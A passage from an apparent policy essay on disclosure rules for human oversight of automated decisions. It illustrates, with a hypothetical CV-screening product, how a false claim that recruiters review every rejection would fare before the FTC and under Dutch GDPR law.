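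### What to publish and what to keep confidential

In Homewood and colleagues' most demanding option, the company publishes a summary of the review and gives the details privately to important stakeholders. The same division could work for documents about human oversight, as long as the developer has a specific reason for each thing it withholds.

| Information | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
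| The kind of oversight, who carries it out, and what share of cases anyone reads | The public | Nobody can understand the claim without it. |
| Test results, with the number and type of planted errors, misses, false alarms and time per case | The public | Customers need them to compare products. |
| Past failures of the oversight | The public, after a fix if early disclosure would help attackers | Other developers can avoid the same failure. |
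| The planted errors themselves | Auditors and regulators | Reviewers who had seen them would recognise them in a test. |
| Exact alert thresholds and security settings | Auditors and regulators | Someone could use them to avoid detection. |
| Logs of individual reviews | Auditors, regulators, and each person for their own case | They contain personal data, but the person may need them to challenge a decision. |
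| The identity of staff who report problems | Only whoever receives the report | Their managers could retaliate. |

Companies will often call the first two rows commercially sensitive. A low detection rate is embarrassing, but a competitor can't use it to work out how to build the product. If a developer would lose sales by publishing the rate, its customers have been buying on a mistaken belief about it.

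Governments that check AI systems need some scrutiny too. In September 2026 a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the public must be able to oversee the government's review, and that Congress needs the framework while it considers legislation. A government can keep the details of a dangerous capability secret and still publish what it tests for and who makes the decisions.

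### One false claim, two routes

Suppose the developer of the CV-screening software sells it in the United States and the Netherlands and says on its website, "A recruiter reviews every rejection before it goes out." At a typical customer, recruiters open 1,350 of the 8,000 proposed rejections a month, and the employer sends the other 6,650 unread.

An American employer discovers this and complains to the FTC, which asks what basis the developer had for the claim. The developer produces a manual that tells recruiters to read every application, and a survey in which most of them said they did. The manual shows only what recruiters were supposed to do, and the survey is weak evidence when the developer has the logs on its own servers. The logs show that the claim was false, and the developer could have checked them in an afternoon.

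If the case ends as Workado's did, the developer must withdraw the claim, tell its customers and accept monitoring, but it pays nothing and the rejected applicants receive no compensation. Each later violation of the order could cost it more than $50,000. The developer then changes its website to say "Recruiters can review every rejection", which is true of any product with a review button. To challenge the new wording, the FTC would have to show that customers take it to mean more than that.

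Meanwhile, a rejected Dutch applicant takes the employer to court under the GDPR. She can't use this route against the developer, because the employer made the decision. The employer repeats the sentence from the website in its defence. A court that followed the Uber ruling would ask what a person had done with her application, and the logs contain no sign that anyone opened it. She would probably win, and the employer would have to explain how the software had assessed her. If it refused, it would face daily penalties and possibly a fine from the data protection authority. It could try to recover its losses from the developer if the contract included the claim.

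Another equally qualified applicant was among the 1,350. A recruiter spent five minutes on his CV, misjudged his foreign degree and agreed with the software. If he challenged the decision, he would probably lose, because a person did take part in it. Neither the FTC's order nor the Dutch judgment would require anyone to read the other 6,649 applications.
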